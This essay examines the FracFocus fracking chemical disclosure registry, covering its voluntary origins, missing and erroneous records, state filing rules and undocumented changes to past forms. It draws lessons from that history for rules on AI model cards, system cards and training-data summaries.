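# What the fracking chemical disclosure registry teaches about AI model transparency rules

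## Fracking fluid, its registry and the documents AI developers publish

FracFocus is an online registry in which US oil and gas companies list the chemicals they pump underground to fracture wells. The Ground Water Protection Council, an association of state water regulators, opened it in April 2011 as a voluntary scheme, and many states later made it the official place to file. Researchers have since measured the gaps in its records. AI developers likewise chose for some years whether to publish documents about their models, and lawmakers have begun to require some of those documents. The two industries have almost nothing in common technically, but rule makers face a similar problem in both because a company knows far more about its product than outsiders do and has commercial reasons to withhold some of that knowledge.

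### What goes down the well

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, extracts oil and gas from rock too dense for them to flow through on their own. A crew pumps fluid down a well at a pressure high enough to crack the rock, and the oil or gas flows out through the cracks. Engineers developed the technique in the 1940s to revive declining oil fields. Combined with horizontal drilling, it let companies produce oil and gas from shale, and by 2015 they were using it in more than 90% of new US wells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hydraulic Fracturing and Safe Drinking Water Act Regulatory Issues*, a briefing for members of Congress.

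Most of the fluid is water, commonly more than 85% by mass, as Underhill, Allison and colleagues (2023) report in *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids*. The second-largest component is the proppant, small solid grains (traditionally sand) that hold the cracks open once the pressure drops. The remaining 0.5 to 2% is a mix of chemicals. Some kill bacteria, some dissolve minerals, and others reduce friction between the fluid and the pipe.

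Real jobs can fall below that range. The first fluid composition in gas producer CNX's *RHL37 Hydraulic Fracturing Fluid Additives* (2025) is 83.4% water and 16.4% quartz, and the other 23 entries total only about 0.08%. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Analysis of Hydraulic Fracturing Fluid Data from the FracFocus Chemical Disclosure Registry* (2015) covered early forms for more than 38,000 wells fractured between January 2011 and February 2013. In webinar slides on that analysis, EPA (2015) reported a median of 14 additive ingredients per form, which together made up a median of 0.43% of the fluid.

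These small shares can amount to thousands of pounds of a chemical in a single job. Underhill and colleagues calculated the amount for ethylene glycol, a main ingredient in antifreeze. In 2022 its median share of the fluid was 0.004% by mass. The median job used 16 million gallons of water, which with the sand makes roughly 150 million pounds of fluid, and 0.004% of that is about 6,000 pounds.

That figure is rough, and probably too high for an average job. It multiplies two medians, and a job with the median amount of water need not have the median share of ethylene glycol. The same paper gives a national total for 2022 of 14.3 million pounds across 4,276 forms, or about 3,300 pounds each, which is still more than a ton and a half of one minor ingredient at one well. The gap is wider for naphthalene, a toxic chemical. Multiplying medians gives 754 pounds, while dividing the national total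 by the number of forms gives about 160.

It also arrives at a much higher concentration than 0.004%. Additives are transported in concentrated form, and crews dilute them while pumping, typically to less than 3 gallons per 1,000 gallons of base fluid, according to *Old versus New Trends in HF Chemicals*, a presentation from the service company Halliburton (Tuck, 2011). *Potential Impacts of Spilled Hydraulic Fracturing Fluid Chemicals on Water Resources* (Knightes, Daiss and colleagues, 2015) notes that a spill on site may therefore be undiluted. The percentage in the finished fluid is a poor guide to the risk from such a spill.

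Sources disagree about how often any of this reaches drinking water. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of 2015, state investigators had not directly connected the fracturing of shale with contaminated groundwater. When they found contamination, they typically blamed failed well casing and cement, problems in operating the well, or surface activities. Underhill and colleagues cite studies that found constituents of fracturing fluid in surface water and groundwater, and list spills, leaking wastewater pits and defective wells as possible routes. Both sources, however, place much of the risk at the surface and in the well itself.

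Tracing the source of contamination is hard, partly because few people test neighboring water wells before drilling starts, and partly because companies keep some of the compounds confidential. A hydrologist who doesn't know which chemicals went down a fracked well doesn't know what to test for. Even when a chemical is named, its safe dose may be unknown. Of 1,084 fracking chemicals for which EPA sought toxicity data, 986 lacked the evidence needed to set a safe long-term oral dose.

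### Additives, ingredients and CAS numbers

That count comes from *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18* (Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi, 2020), which also gives an example of how the chemicals are packaged. Service companies sell additives, which are commercial products and usually mixtures. Halliburton sells one called HAI-404M, a corrosion inhibitor whose ingredients include 1-(benzyl)quinolinium chloride, isopropanol and methanol. The company that runs the well, the operator, files one disclosure form for each fracturing job, and one form can cover several additives with several ingredients each.

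The third piece is the CAS number, a unique number that the Chemical Abstracts Service gives each chemical substance. It matters because chemical names are unreliable. In the CNX list, methanol appears as the misspelled "Methyl Alchol", and only the CAS number beside it, 67-56-1, puts its identity beyond doubt. Two CNX compositions list the number 64742-53-6 under different names, once as a hydrotreated petroleum distillate and once as "White Mineral Oil", so anyone searching by name would count one chemical as two. FracFocus recommends relying on the number over the name, so Underhill and colleagues counted an ingredient as withheld whenever the number field held a phrase such as "proprietary" or "trade secret".

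CNX's first composition has four such entries out of 25: a hydrotreated distillate, an ethoxylated alcohol, "fatty nitrogen derived amides" and a phosphonic acid salt. A chemist can identify the chemical family from these names but not the exact substance.

A withholding rate for FracFocus means little unless the reader knows whether it is based on forms, records or mass. CNX withheld 4 of the 25 ingredient records on its form, or 16%. By mass, it withheld about 0.014% of the fluid, but about 18% of everything other than water and quartz. A count of forms with at least one withheld ingredient would include this form.

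### Why disclosure fell to the states

The Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 directs EPA to regulate the injection of fluids underground to protect sources of drinking water. For two decades EPA did not apply it to fracking. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that fracturing coal beds for methane in Alabama was underground injection under the Act. EPA studied the practice and reported in 2004 that the risk to drinking water was small, except where companies used diesel fuel, and that national regulation was unnecessary.

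Congress settled the matter the next year by rewriting the definition of "underground injection". Section 322 of the Energy Policy Act, *Public Law 109–58* (2005), excluded "fluids or propping agents (other than diesel fuels)" in fracturing for oil, gas or geothermal energy. The definition had previously excluded only natural gas storage. The 2005 wording is still in force in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. By 2015 several bills had proposed to reverse the change, but none had passed.

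The exemption removed fracking without diesel from a federal permitting system through which, as Trickey and colleagues note, the government might otherwise have obtained chemical data. It is not a secrecy rule, and its text does not mention chemical names.

The Congressional Research Service's *Hydraulic Fracturing*, a March 2013 survey of disclosure rules, found no federal law that required detailed information about the composition of a fracturing fluid. Workplace-safety rules did require data sheets for hazardous chemicals, but the sheets did not have to include CAS numbers, and whoever prepared them could sometimes choose to leave out a chemical's identity. A separate law on emergency planning applied to certain hazardous chemicals only above set quantities. States had long managed oil and gas, and at least 15 had written some kind of disclosure rule by the time of the survey.

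### What counts as a trade secret

Supporters of disclosure argued that doctors need to know what a patient has been exposed to, health researchers need the data, and regulators need to know what to look for in water before drilling begins. Additive manufacturers replied that a published ingredient list would reveal their formulas to competitors. Their objection relies on the legal category of trade secrets, which has a fairly precise definition.

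Under federal law, in the U.S. Code (2021), a trade secret can be almost any kind of business or technical information, formulas included, if it meets certain conditions. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries, sets them out in three steps:

1. The information is actually secret: others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.
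2. The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
3. It has economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret.

Most states apply much the same test through the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law. Case Western Reserve University's *Trade Secrets* reproduces the act's definition.

A supplier that wants to keep the recipe of a corrosion inhibitor secret must show that rivals don't know the recipe and can't easily work it out, that it guards the recipe, and that secrecy gives it a competitive advantage. It doesn't have to show that the contents are harmless, because hazard isn't part of the definition of a trade secret. A recipe can be valuable for its combination and proportions even if any chemist could name each ingredient. Much of the argument over FracFocus is about the separate question of whether protecting a recipe requires hiding an ingredient's identity.

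The definition also includes no procedure for checking a claim before the company makes it. According to Underhill and colleagues, courts have largely accepted that the composition of fracturing fluid can be a trade secret, but have rarely demanded the kind of registration or oversight that patents require. Unless a state requires substantiation, a written justification submitted to an authority that can reject it, the company itself decides whether its claim meets the definition.

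### The AI documents

For AI, four kinds of document do the work of a disclosure form, or part of it.

A model card is a document describing an AI model's purpose, tests and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in a 2019 paper. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), published by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, lists the usual contents: intended uses and predictable unintended ones, measured performance for different groups and settings, descriptions of the training and test data, and ethical caveats.

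A system card is the longer safety and capability report that a developer publishes with a major AI model. In 2024 NTIA still used the term slightly differently, for an account of how a whole system, often several models working together, performs a specific task such as computing a ranking.

A training-data summary is a public description of the data used to train a model. Of the four documents, it is the closest to an ingredient list. Meta's March 2023 model card for its language model LLaMA gave percentages by source, including 67% from CCNet, a collection of web text, and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. Four months later, for Llama 2, the company disclosed only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources" and said that none came from Meta's own products or services. Fracking forms also contain general descriptions like this one.

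An incident report is a notice to an authority or the public that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. It is written after the event, so its closest equivalent in the oil field is a spill report rather than the FracFocus form.

A FracFocus form has fixed fields, and the CAS number identifies each disclosed chemical the same way on every form. By contrast, NTIA found that AI documents varied so much in breadth and depth that readers could not meaningfully compare models, or tell whether a developer had left something out deliberately or did not know it. The agency suggested food labels, the federal database of company filings and the federal database of adverse drug events as precedents. It did not mention FracFocus, and the studies of FracFocus are not about AI, so any lesson carried from one field to the other is an inference and needs to be argued case by case.

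### Four questions for any disclosure rule

The same four questions apply to a well's disclosure form and to a model's system card:

1. Who must report what, and who checks it?
2. What may the company withhold, and who decides?
3. Can people search the records together?
4. Who used the records, and what changed?

The first two are close to what lawyers already ask. The Congressional Research Service compared state fracking laws by which parties must disclose and to whom, how specific they must be, what protection trade secrets get, and when the disclosure is due. Its list has no separate heading for checking whether disclosures are accurate. Checking deserves its own place because an operator can fill in every field of a form and still get the chemicals wrong.

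The other two questions concern what happens after filing. A family living beside a well needs only the form for that well, but a researcher studying where companies use naphthalene, and how much, needs all the forms in a format that a computer can analyze. FracFocus published many forms before outsiders could easily analyze them together. The question about use is the hardest to answer, because a registry can be complete and searchable without changing what companies pump into the ground. Answering it requires evidence from outside the registry, such as measurements of water quality before and after a disclosure rule took effect.

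## The voluntary registry, 2011 to 2013

In June 2009, four years after Congress exempted most fracking from the Safe Drinking Water Act, Democrats introduced twin bills to undo the exemption, as Lustgarten reported in *FRAC Act* (2009). The House version of the Fracturing Responsibility and Awareness of Chemicals (FRAC) Act, *HR 2766* (2009), would have required anyone fracturing a well to tell the state which chemicals the fluid contained, and required the state to post the list online. Companies could have kept their "proprietary chemical formulas" secret, except when a doctor or nurse needed the details in an emergency.

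By the fall of 2010 the bills had 69 cosponsors in the House and nine in the Senate. Inside Climate News' *Is Voluntary Disclosure of Fracking Fluids on the Internet Enough?* called their chances slim because Republicans were expected to make big gains that November. The bills died in committee. Their sponsors tried again in March 2011, but that attempt also failed.

### A registry run by state officials

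By then the voluntary registry, FracFocus, was almost ready. The Ground Water Protection Council had announced it in September 2010 with its partner, the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission, which represents the governors of oil and gas states. That December, three industry associations, including the gas producers' group America's Natural Gas Alliance (ANGA), endorsed it in a joint statement (ANGA, 2010). The Railroad Commission of Texas, the state's oil and gas regulator, expected the project to take a year and cost about $3 million (*National Groups to Coordinate Hydraulic Fracturing Chemical Registry*, 2010).

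Critics saw the registry as an attempt to head off a federal law. *Frac Out of Focus*, by the environmental group Earthworks, called the site a way to "thwart passage" of the FRAC Act. Dan Yates, the Council's associate director, said in WHYY's *Transparency about fracking chemicals remains elusive*, "We were just trying to do some good." The legal scholar Hannah Wiseman concluded in *The Private Role in Public Fracturing Disclosure and Regulation* that federal "threats" were perhaps part of the reason for the registry, along with public demand and competitive pressure.

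The industry preferred the states. In the December statement, the head of one trade association called them "the only appropriate organizations" for the job. But the bills were already in trouble by the fall of 2010, before FracFocus existed, so the site probably didn't cause them to fail. Oil and gas executives later argued that it helped remove the need for new federal oversight.

Neither body that ran the registry was neutral on that point. Wiseman notes that the Council had passed a resolution against federal regulation of fracking and that the Commission received some industry money. The Council now manages the registry alone, according to FracFocus' *About Us*.

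Two trade groups, America's Natural Gas Alliance and the American Petroleum Institute, covered part of the registry's running costs. The Council's executive director, Mike Paque, was "unapologetic" about this, since companies benefited from the site. He also said that about $1.5 million in Energy Department grants had gone into building it. These details come from an August 2012 Bloomberg investigation, which The City Wire republished as *Fracking hazards obscured in failure to disclose wells*.

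The registry's own timeline, in FracFocus (2022), puts the start of the department's funding in fall 2012, more than a year after the launch. Bloomberg's version is more convincing because it draws on both grant records and the Council's director. The budget was small, at $527,000 in 2011 and about $1.4 million in each of the next two years, according to the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Task Force Report on FracFocus 2.0* (2014). That report also lists the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) among the funders.

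### What a visitor found

The site opened on April 11, 2011, with 444 forms from 37 companies. A visitor could look up wells in an area and open each well's form as a PDF. The top of the form gave the operator, the location, the fracture date, the depth of the well and the total volume of water. Below that, a table listed each additive, its supplier's trade name and its purpose, followed by the ingredients with their CAS numbers and maximum concentrations.

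Many visitors found no form to open. Wendy Leonard, a mother in Erie, Colorado, saw a crew drilling near her children's school and asked state regulators about wells in the area. They sent her to FracFocus, where, she told Bloomberg, she "wouldn't find anything".

Konschnik, Holden and Shasteen (2013) complained in *Legal Fractures in Chemical Disclosure Laws*, a Harvard Law School report, that visitors to FracFocus could open only one PDF at a time and could not search across forms. They found some Texas forms that listed choline chloride in an additive called Clay-Max, and others that said only that Clay-Max had no hazardous ingredients. A landowner with one of the vaguer forms would not have known that a form for someone else's well named the chemical. She also couldn't use a public-records request to get more information from FracFocus, because its organizers held that public-records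 laws did not apply to them.

FracFocus staff did not review what companies filed. The software flagged invalid dates, invalid well numbers, and coordinates outside North America, but it did not appear to reject false CAS numbers. An operator who spotted a mistake could take a form down for correction, and if nobody acted within 90 days, the system deleted the form.

The first version of the form also covered only the hazardous chemicals listed on workplace safety data sheets. Konschnik and colleagues quote an EDF official who said in 2012 that Halliburton and other companies estimated that probably half of all fracking chemicals fell outside that category. An operator could therefore fill in the form correctly and still leave out much of the mixture. The second version, which became compulsory in June 2013 for anyone filing, added a section for the other chemicals.

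### How many wells were missing

No official national list of fractured wells existed, so Bloomberg built a substitute from state records. Its reporters chose eight states with reliable dates: Arkansas, Colorado, Louisiana, Montana, Oklahoma, Texas, Utah and Wyoming. Companies there told regulators that 18,158 wells had been completed or had started producing between April 11 and December 31, 2011. FracFocus had forms for 8,555 of them.

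The state records did not show which wells had been fractured, but regulators in each state said at least 85% had been. At 85%, about 15,430 wells should have had a form, and 45% of those had none. If companies had fractured every well, the missing share would be 53%, so Bloomberg's headline figure is at the low end of the range.

Participation varied enormously between companies, as these figures from The City Wire show.

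| Company | Wells in state records | Share on FracFocus |
|---|---|---|
| Chesapeake Energy | 1,148 | 85% |
| Exxon Mobil | 856 | 72% |
| SandRidge Energy | 779 | 16% |
| Concho Resources | 160 | 0% |
| QEP Resources | 153 | 48% |
| Royal Dutch Shell | 115 | 93% |
| Continental Resources | 64 | 16% |

Shell said it had not fractured its eight wells that were missing from FracFocus. Chesapeake said most of its missing wells dated from before February 15, 2011, when it began reporting. Apache's gaps are harder to excuse, because it told shareholders that it had disclosed all its US fracturing jobs for 2011 when it had reported only about half its fractured wells in Texas and Oklahoma. Only 88 of the 1,126 companies in the state records had any wells on FracFocus, and they supplied all 8,555 forms. Some of the other 1,038 may not have used fracking.

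Other counts are consistent with this. The Council's analysis found that companies had reported about half of all fractured wells nationally, and Texas regulators found about half in their state before they made disclosure compulsory. *West Virginia Fracking* (2012), by SkyTruth, a nonprofit that collects environmental data, found that the chemicals remained unknown for two of every three wells in that state. Pennsylvania did somewhat better, with 59% of newly drilled wells on the site in 2011. Half is probably close to the true share, because the registry's operator and its critics reached similar figures.

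Green (2012), in *FracFocus Turns One!*, an American Petroleum Institute post celebrating the registry's first year, reported 130 companies and more than 15,000 wells but did not estimate how many wells should have been included. Bloomberg could estimate this only because states keep separate records of wells. Anyone judging a voluntary scheme for AI system cards will likewise need an independent list of the models that developers have released.

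### Errors in the forms

EDF staff checked the Texas filings for July 2012, which covered 868 wells. *A Red Flag On Disclosure Of Hydraulic Fracturing Chemicals* (Anderson, 2012) reported that 29% of the CAS numbers in them did not exist, so nobody could use those numbers to look up a chemical's toxicity. EDF used data that SkyTruth and a company called Pivot Upstream had extracted from the PDFs, and Anderson acknowledged that this could raise questions about extraction errors.

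The most thorough check came from EPA in 2015. The agency obtained all 39,136 forms that operators had filed in the first format before March 1, 2013. Operators had submitted spreadsheets, which the website turned into PDFs, so EPA had to write software to turn them back into tables. It could not extract any data from 606 of the forms. After removing duplicates and forms outside its study dates, EPA had about 1.2 million ingredient records from 36,544 forms.

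Of those records, 35% had no valid CAS number. EPA counted false numbers, blank fields, trade-secret entries and data that its software had put in the wrong column, often because an operator had altered the template. EDF's 29% covered only false numbers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Trade secrets account for less than a third of EPA's 35%. Even if every confidential record lacked a valid number, some 300,000 other records, about a quarter of the total, lacked one too.

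The concentrations were unreliable too. About 22% of records had no valid figure for either the additive or the finished fluid. Some impossible values passed EPA's filter because they fell between 0 and 100%. For example, the median concentration of sodium hydroxide was 0.0092% of the fluid, but extreme entries, including one of 100%, made the average more than ten times higher. EPA used medians for this reason.

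A wrong CAS number could also pass if it belonged to a real chemical. EPA assumed that valid numbers were correct, and said its checks could not show whether operators had entered accurate data.

The data covered 428 operators in 20 states, but Texas accounted for 48% of the forms. For 58% of the forms, no rule required the operator to use FracFocus at the time. EPA concluded that its database "cannot be assumed to be complete" and did not extrapolate the results to all fractured wells in the country. Inside Climate News' *Fracking Companies Keep 10% of Chemicals Secret, EPA Says* raised a further worry, that only the best-behaved companies had volunteered. Bloomberg's figures suggest this was at least partly true, since Shell's practices are well represented in the early data and Concho's are absent.

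### The case for the registry

Despite these faults, FracFocus was one of the few sources available to the public. No federal law required such lists, and even Konschnik and colleagues, who thought the site unfit for enforcing state laws, counted only six states with any disclosure rule when it opened. Some of those rules required very little. Wiseman points out that a citizen might have had to travel to the well site to read the safety data sheets.

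By December 2012, 20 months after launch, the registry held forms for 33,606 wells. Anderson called this impressive in the same post that reported the false CAS numbers. Forms for half the wells were an improvement for people who previously had almost none. The FRAC Act would have required more, but it had produced no disclosure.

The strongest endorsement came from the Department of Energy's outside advisers. In November 2013, responding to a request from Senator Ron Wyden, Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz asked the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board to review the site. The ten-member task force included the presidents of EDF and the Natural Resources Defense Council, another environmental group, and the chief technology officer of ConocoPhillips. In a February 2014 draft that all ten members supported, the task force said FracFocus had "greatly improved public disclosure quickly and with a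 significant degree of uniformity". The board approved the final report in March, according to the Department of Energy's *SEAB FracFocus Review* (2014). The reviewers were not fully independent, since both the department and EDF had helped pay for the registry.

"Uniformity" is fair, because companies across the country filled in the same basic form. For the rest, the task force relied mainly on growth in registered wells, giving figures of 14,246 for 2011, 24,570 for 2012 and 62,410 for 2013, which it described as a more than fourfold increase. But the 2013 figure has to be a running total, because the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *FracFocus 2.0 Task Force Meeting* (2014) put all forms filed since the launch at 62,887. The 2012 figure can't be a year-end total, because Anderson had already counted 33,606 wells that December. If it is the number added during 2012, companies added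 about 23,600 wells in 2013, slightly fewer than the year before.

Part of the growth came from state requirements. The same table shows the number of states requiring companies to use FracFocus rising from 2 to 8 to 14. The figures show that the registry grew "quickly", but they don't separate voluntary disclosures from required ones or give the share of fractured wells still missing.

The task force was less confident about accuracy. It found various errors in a limited sample of records, partly because many companies contributed data to a single form. It recommended an independent audit that would trace the data from the operator's field records and the service company's job tickets to the FracFocus entry. Bloomberg had compared forms with lists of wells, and EDF and EPA had looked for faults in the forms themselves, but none had checked whether a form matched what the crew pumped.

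## State laws that made the private registry the place to file

States began writing FracFocus into their rules within a year of its launch. In February 2012 Texas became the fifth state to require companies to file there for each well, according to *More States Ordering Disclosure of Fracking Chemicals*, a news item from the Society of Environmental Journalists. In April 2013 Konschnik and colleagues counted 18 states that required some disclosure of fracking chemicals. Eleven of those directed or allowed companies to file on FracFocus: Texas, Oklahoma, Louisiana, Mississippi, Colorado, Utah, Montana, the two Dakotas, Ohio and Pennsylvania. In *Hydraulic fracturing chemicals reporting*, Konschnik and Dayalu (2016) counted 28 states that required disclosure and 23 that directed companies to the registry.

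Growth then slowed. FracFocus' *Chemicals & Public Disclosure*, updated in March 2022, reports that 27 states require or allow filing on the site. FracFocus' *Groundwater Protection*, which is undated, gives the same number and reports that 30 of the 34 oil and gas states have public disclosure rules. The 27 isn't quite comparable to the 23, which would exclude states that merely allow filing on FracFocus.

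The number of states with a disclosure rule also depends on how the rule is defined. In *Falling Through the Cracks* (2014), McFeeley found that about a third of the thirty-odd states with fracking had no such rule. McFeeley counted only rules that put the information online, available without a records request or a visit to a regulator's office, so Idaho is on the Harvard list but not on McFeeley's.

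States chose FracFocus largely because it already existed. Konschnik told a 2015 seminar that states saw chemical reporting "as an easy way to regulate", according to Harvard Kennedy School's *The Role of Chemicals Reporting in Controlling Hydraulic Fracturing Risks*. An agency with few staff could leave the collecting and publishing to someone else. The industry also lobbied for the site, because a single form would spare companies from meeting different requirements in each state (Dundon, Abkowitz and Camp, 2015, *The real value of FracFocus as a regulatory tool*). California, however, planned an alternative registry in its draft fracking rules, according to *California, North Dakota Differ on Fracking Chemical Disclosure* in the trade publication NGI.

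### Deadlines without dates

These laws set deadlines for filing and penalties for missing them. Louisiana gave operators 20 days after completing a well, Montana, Pennsylvania and South Dakota gave them 30, and North Dakota and Ohio gave them 60. Colorado could fine a late filer up to $1,000 a day, to a maximum of $10,000, and North Dakota could fine up to $12,500 a day. Ohio could suspend work at a well if the form was more than 30 days late and the state had tried to contact the operator.

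To impose any of these penalties, a state has to know when the form arrived. Konschnik and colleagues found that in 2013 FracFocus did not notify a state when a company filed, and the form did not show its submission date. Of the eleven states, only Texas required operators to send it a copy. Pennsylvania collected similar information on its own form. In the other states, an official trying to catch a late filer would have had to search the site for that well every day until a form appeared. The second version of the registry may have been able to send notifications, but no state rule required it to.

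Dundon and colleagues disputed this. They pointed out that the Harvard team had interviewed only two state officials, apparently without asking either about timing. At least a year later, they ran their own survey of regulators. They contacted 20 states and 14 replied, but only nine answered the question about notification. Four chose "very timely", one chose "timely" and four chose "other". Several in the last group said they pulled the data from the site on their own schedule.

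The survey paper seems to overstate its case when it says these answers directly contradict the Harvard report. A regulator who has to fetch the forms is describing roughly what Konschnik and colleagues complained about, and the registry's managers had upgraded the site between the two studies. The survey is better evidence that some states used the registry. One regulator used it at least twice a week to find companies that were breaking the rules. Of the 13 states that gave an overall rating, 11 were satisfied or very satisfied and none was dissatisfied, though these ratings don't show whether companies filed on time.

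### One national form, many state laws

FracFocus gave every operator the same form, but each state had its own reporting requirements. Konschnik and colleagues found several items that state law required and the form had no proper place for.

| State | What the law required | What the form had |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Louisiana, Mississippi, Oklahoma, Texas | Type of base fluid | Total water volume only |
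| Pennsylvania | Whether the job used recycled water | No field |
| Ohio | Amount and source of recycled water | No field |
| Montana | Actual concentrations | Maximum concentrations only |
| Texas | Contact details for any business claiming a trade secret | No specific field |

Some operators tried to comply anyway. Operators of four Ohio wells reported how much fresh and recycled water they used, but not where it came from. A few operators in Montana seem to have typed actual concentrations at the right-hand edge of the table, where the upload process jumbled the numbers. Most Texas forms with trade-secret entries had no contact details, although a doctor treating an exposed worker might need to call the company.

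The second version of the form often included a new note at the bottom that the operator was "not responsible for inaccurate and/or incomplete information" about chemicals missing from workplace safety sheets. But in at least six of the states using FracFocus, the law made operators as responsible for those chemicals as for the rest.

Konschnik and colleagues wanted a form for each state, or at least labels that covered the differences between states, such as "maximum or actual concentrations". Dundon and colleagues replied that no regulator in their survey had objected to the lack of state forms, but they acknowledged that they hadn't asked about it.

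### Deleted forms and missing records

The registry's 90-day deletion rule mattered more once filing was compulsory. Suppose an Ohio operator files on time, notices a wrong concentration two weeks later and takes the form down to fix it. If the operator then forgets about it for 90 days, the registry deletes the form, and the state has no copy to show that the company filed. Leaving the mistake alone carries no such risk. Konschnik and colleagues concluded that the design discouraged corrections.

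The whole registry could have disappeared in the same way. Most of the eleven states had not named another place to file if FracFocus closed. Texas was an exception, because its Railroad Commission would post disclosures on its own website until it chose a replacement.

The two organizations that manage FracFocus also claimed to be exempt from public-records law, although FracFocus describes them as bodies "whose members are state government officials". Wiseman notes that one of them, the Ground Water Protection Council, is legally a nonprofit association, a 501(c)(6) organization in tax law.

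Ohio law let a landowner near a well challenge a company's claim that an ingredient was a trade secret. But the company could file with FracFocus instead of the state. That could cancel the landowner's right, because the state agency then had no record to appeal over. Colorado partly avoided the problem by making companies file their trade secret claims with the state even when they sent the chemical list to FracFocus.

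### The search deadline that FracFocus missed

Only Colorado and Pennsylvania had set requirements for the registry itself. Both called for a searchable database by January 1, 2013, but FracFocus missed the deadline.

Little happened as a result. Colorado's rule required companies to send their disclosures to the state as well as to FracFocus starting February 1. When one of the Harvard researchers called the state's Oil and Gas Conservation Commission on February 12, its representative seemed unaware of the requirement. Pennsylvania's law required the state's environment department to investigate whether it could put searchable records on its own site, but the department had not posted any by April.

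Colorado's backup meant extra paperwork for operators, and Pennsylvania's meant a feasibility study for the state, but neither imposed anything on FracFocus. A state could have stopped using the registry, but most had no other place for companies to file. Konschnik and colleagues concluded that any one state had limited power over the site and that the federal government should set minimum standards.

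### What deadlines did, and what enforcement added

Konschnik studied reporting times again with Archana Dayalu, a doctoral student in earth sciences, using 96,449 forms that companies submitted between March 2011 and April 2015. State deadlines shortened the time companies took to report, but compliance stayed low where states gave no sign that they would enforce the rules.

In Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi, operators filed more than 70% of forms late, according to Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?*. Tight deadlines, rather than unusually slow companies, may explain some of this. A form filed 40 days after completion was late in Louisiana but well within North Dakota's deadline. Late-filing rates show how well companies obeyed each state's law but are a poor guide to which state's residents got the information soonest.

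In 2012, more than a third of Colorado's forms were late. In mid-2013 the state announced that it would begin enforcing its deadlines in July, and soon afterwards the late share fell to 5%. Konschnik called this a "pretty strong reaction" but acknowledged that it was only a correlation.

The drop may have at least one other explanation. FracFocus made the second version of its form compulsory in June 2013, almost exactly when Colorado made its announcement, so operators everywhere were changing how they filed. If the new form caused the drop, late filing should also have fallen sharply in other states, and a before-and-after comparison with a state that announced nothing would help to separate the two explanations. Even so, a fall from over a third to 5% is large, and it fits the wider finding that deadlines alone did not produce compliance. It also took little enforcement effort, since it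 followed an announcement rather than many fines.

### Diesel entries that disappeared

The Energy Policy Act's exemption for fracking does not cover diesel fuel, so a company that fractures a well with diesel needs a federal permit. An entry for diesel or kerosene on a FracFocus form could therefore be evidence that the company had broken the law.

In August 2014 the Environmental Integrity Project, an environmental group in Washington, reported that 33 companies had used diesel fuels without a permit in at least 351 wells since 2010. It said that in about 30% of those cases, the company had later removed the diesel from its form. According to ProPublica's *Drillers Illegally Using Diesel Fuel to Frack*, FracFocus had no way to track changes, but the group found them by comparing the forms then on the site with older FracFocus data it had bought from PIVOT Upstream Group, a Houston consulting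 firm.

The industry's main objection was to the word "diesel". Energy In Depth, the communications and research arm of an oil producers' association, published its rebuttal, *EIP Diesel Fuel Report Lacks Data Integrity* (2014), the same day. It accused the Environmental Integrity Project of applying a 2014 EPA definition to earlier wells. Much of the argument concerned kerosene, which EPA had already listed as a diesel fuel in a May 2012 draft. In its *Fact Sheet*, the Environmental Integrity Project replied that drilling companies' own safety sheets commonly gave kerosene as a trade name for No. 1 diesel. The definition affects whether the companies needed permits, but it does not explain why the entries changed.

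Six companies had altered forms, and Pioneer Natural Resources made 62 of the changes. A Pioneer vice president confirmed that the company had used trace amounts of kerosene in 2011, but said its other wells were on the list because of "coding errors" that an internal quality check was finding and fixing.

The finding that operators altered past entries holds up, at least for the company that made the most changes, but the accusation that they did it to hide violations remains unproven. An honest correction and a cover-up looked identical on the FracFocus site because the new form replaced the old one in both cases. Checking Pioneer's account would have required records from outside the registry, such as the service company's job tickets.

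If a registry stores each version with the date of the change and the operator's reason for it, an investigator can see that a chemical was once on the form and ask about it. The log also protects honest companies. Pioneer could have pointed to a dated note saying that someone had entered the wrong code. In an October 2014 letter to EPA about 243 more wells, the Environmental Integrity Project (2014) complained that operators could still change disclosures "without leaving any trace". AI developers usually publish system cards as files on their own websites, which they could also change without a trace. A reader who relied on the first version can't prove what was in it unless somebody saved a copy.

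### What FracFocus repaired

FracFocus fixed some of these faults fairly soon. Besides the longer chemical list, the second version added searches by CAS number or date range and checked for errors as companies entered data, according to Dundon and colleagues. By the time of their survey, regulators could also run their own reports through the site. In May 2015 FracFocus began offering its data in bulk.

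A third version, due later in 2015, was meant to further improve accuracy and searching and to give regulators and the public easier access. It drew on the advice of the Energy Department's task force, which had also asked for better data storage and retention, according to the law firm Babst Calland's *Energy Department Advisory Board Recommends Improvements to FracFocus*. But neither list of upgrades includes a history of changes, an end to the 90-day deletion rule or separate forms for each state.

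FracFocus had no authority to fix other faults. One regulator told Dundon and colleagues that trade-secret procedures were "not FracFocus' purview", which is fair, because a website can't rule on a legal claim. States could have dealt with several of the problems by requiring a copy of every form, as Texas did. The copies would have given them a record of when each form arrived, a backup if it was deleted, and a document subject to their own records laws.

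### The federal rule that never took effect

The federal government did try to set a rule for oil and gas operations on federal and tribal land, which had about 95,000 wells, according to *Conflicting Theories at Play* (McCormick, 2016). The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) issued the rule in March 2015, after almost five years of work and more than 1.5 million public comments on an earlier draft.

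Konschnik and colleagues had urged the bureau to set minimum requirements for any registry rather than name FracFocus in its rule, so that a competitor could take over if FracFocus fell short. In the final rule, the bureau nevertheless told operators to report their chemicals to FracFocus, which it called the "quickest, most cost-effective way" to publish them. The rule also covered well construction, waste storage and advance approval of fracking jobs.

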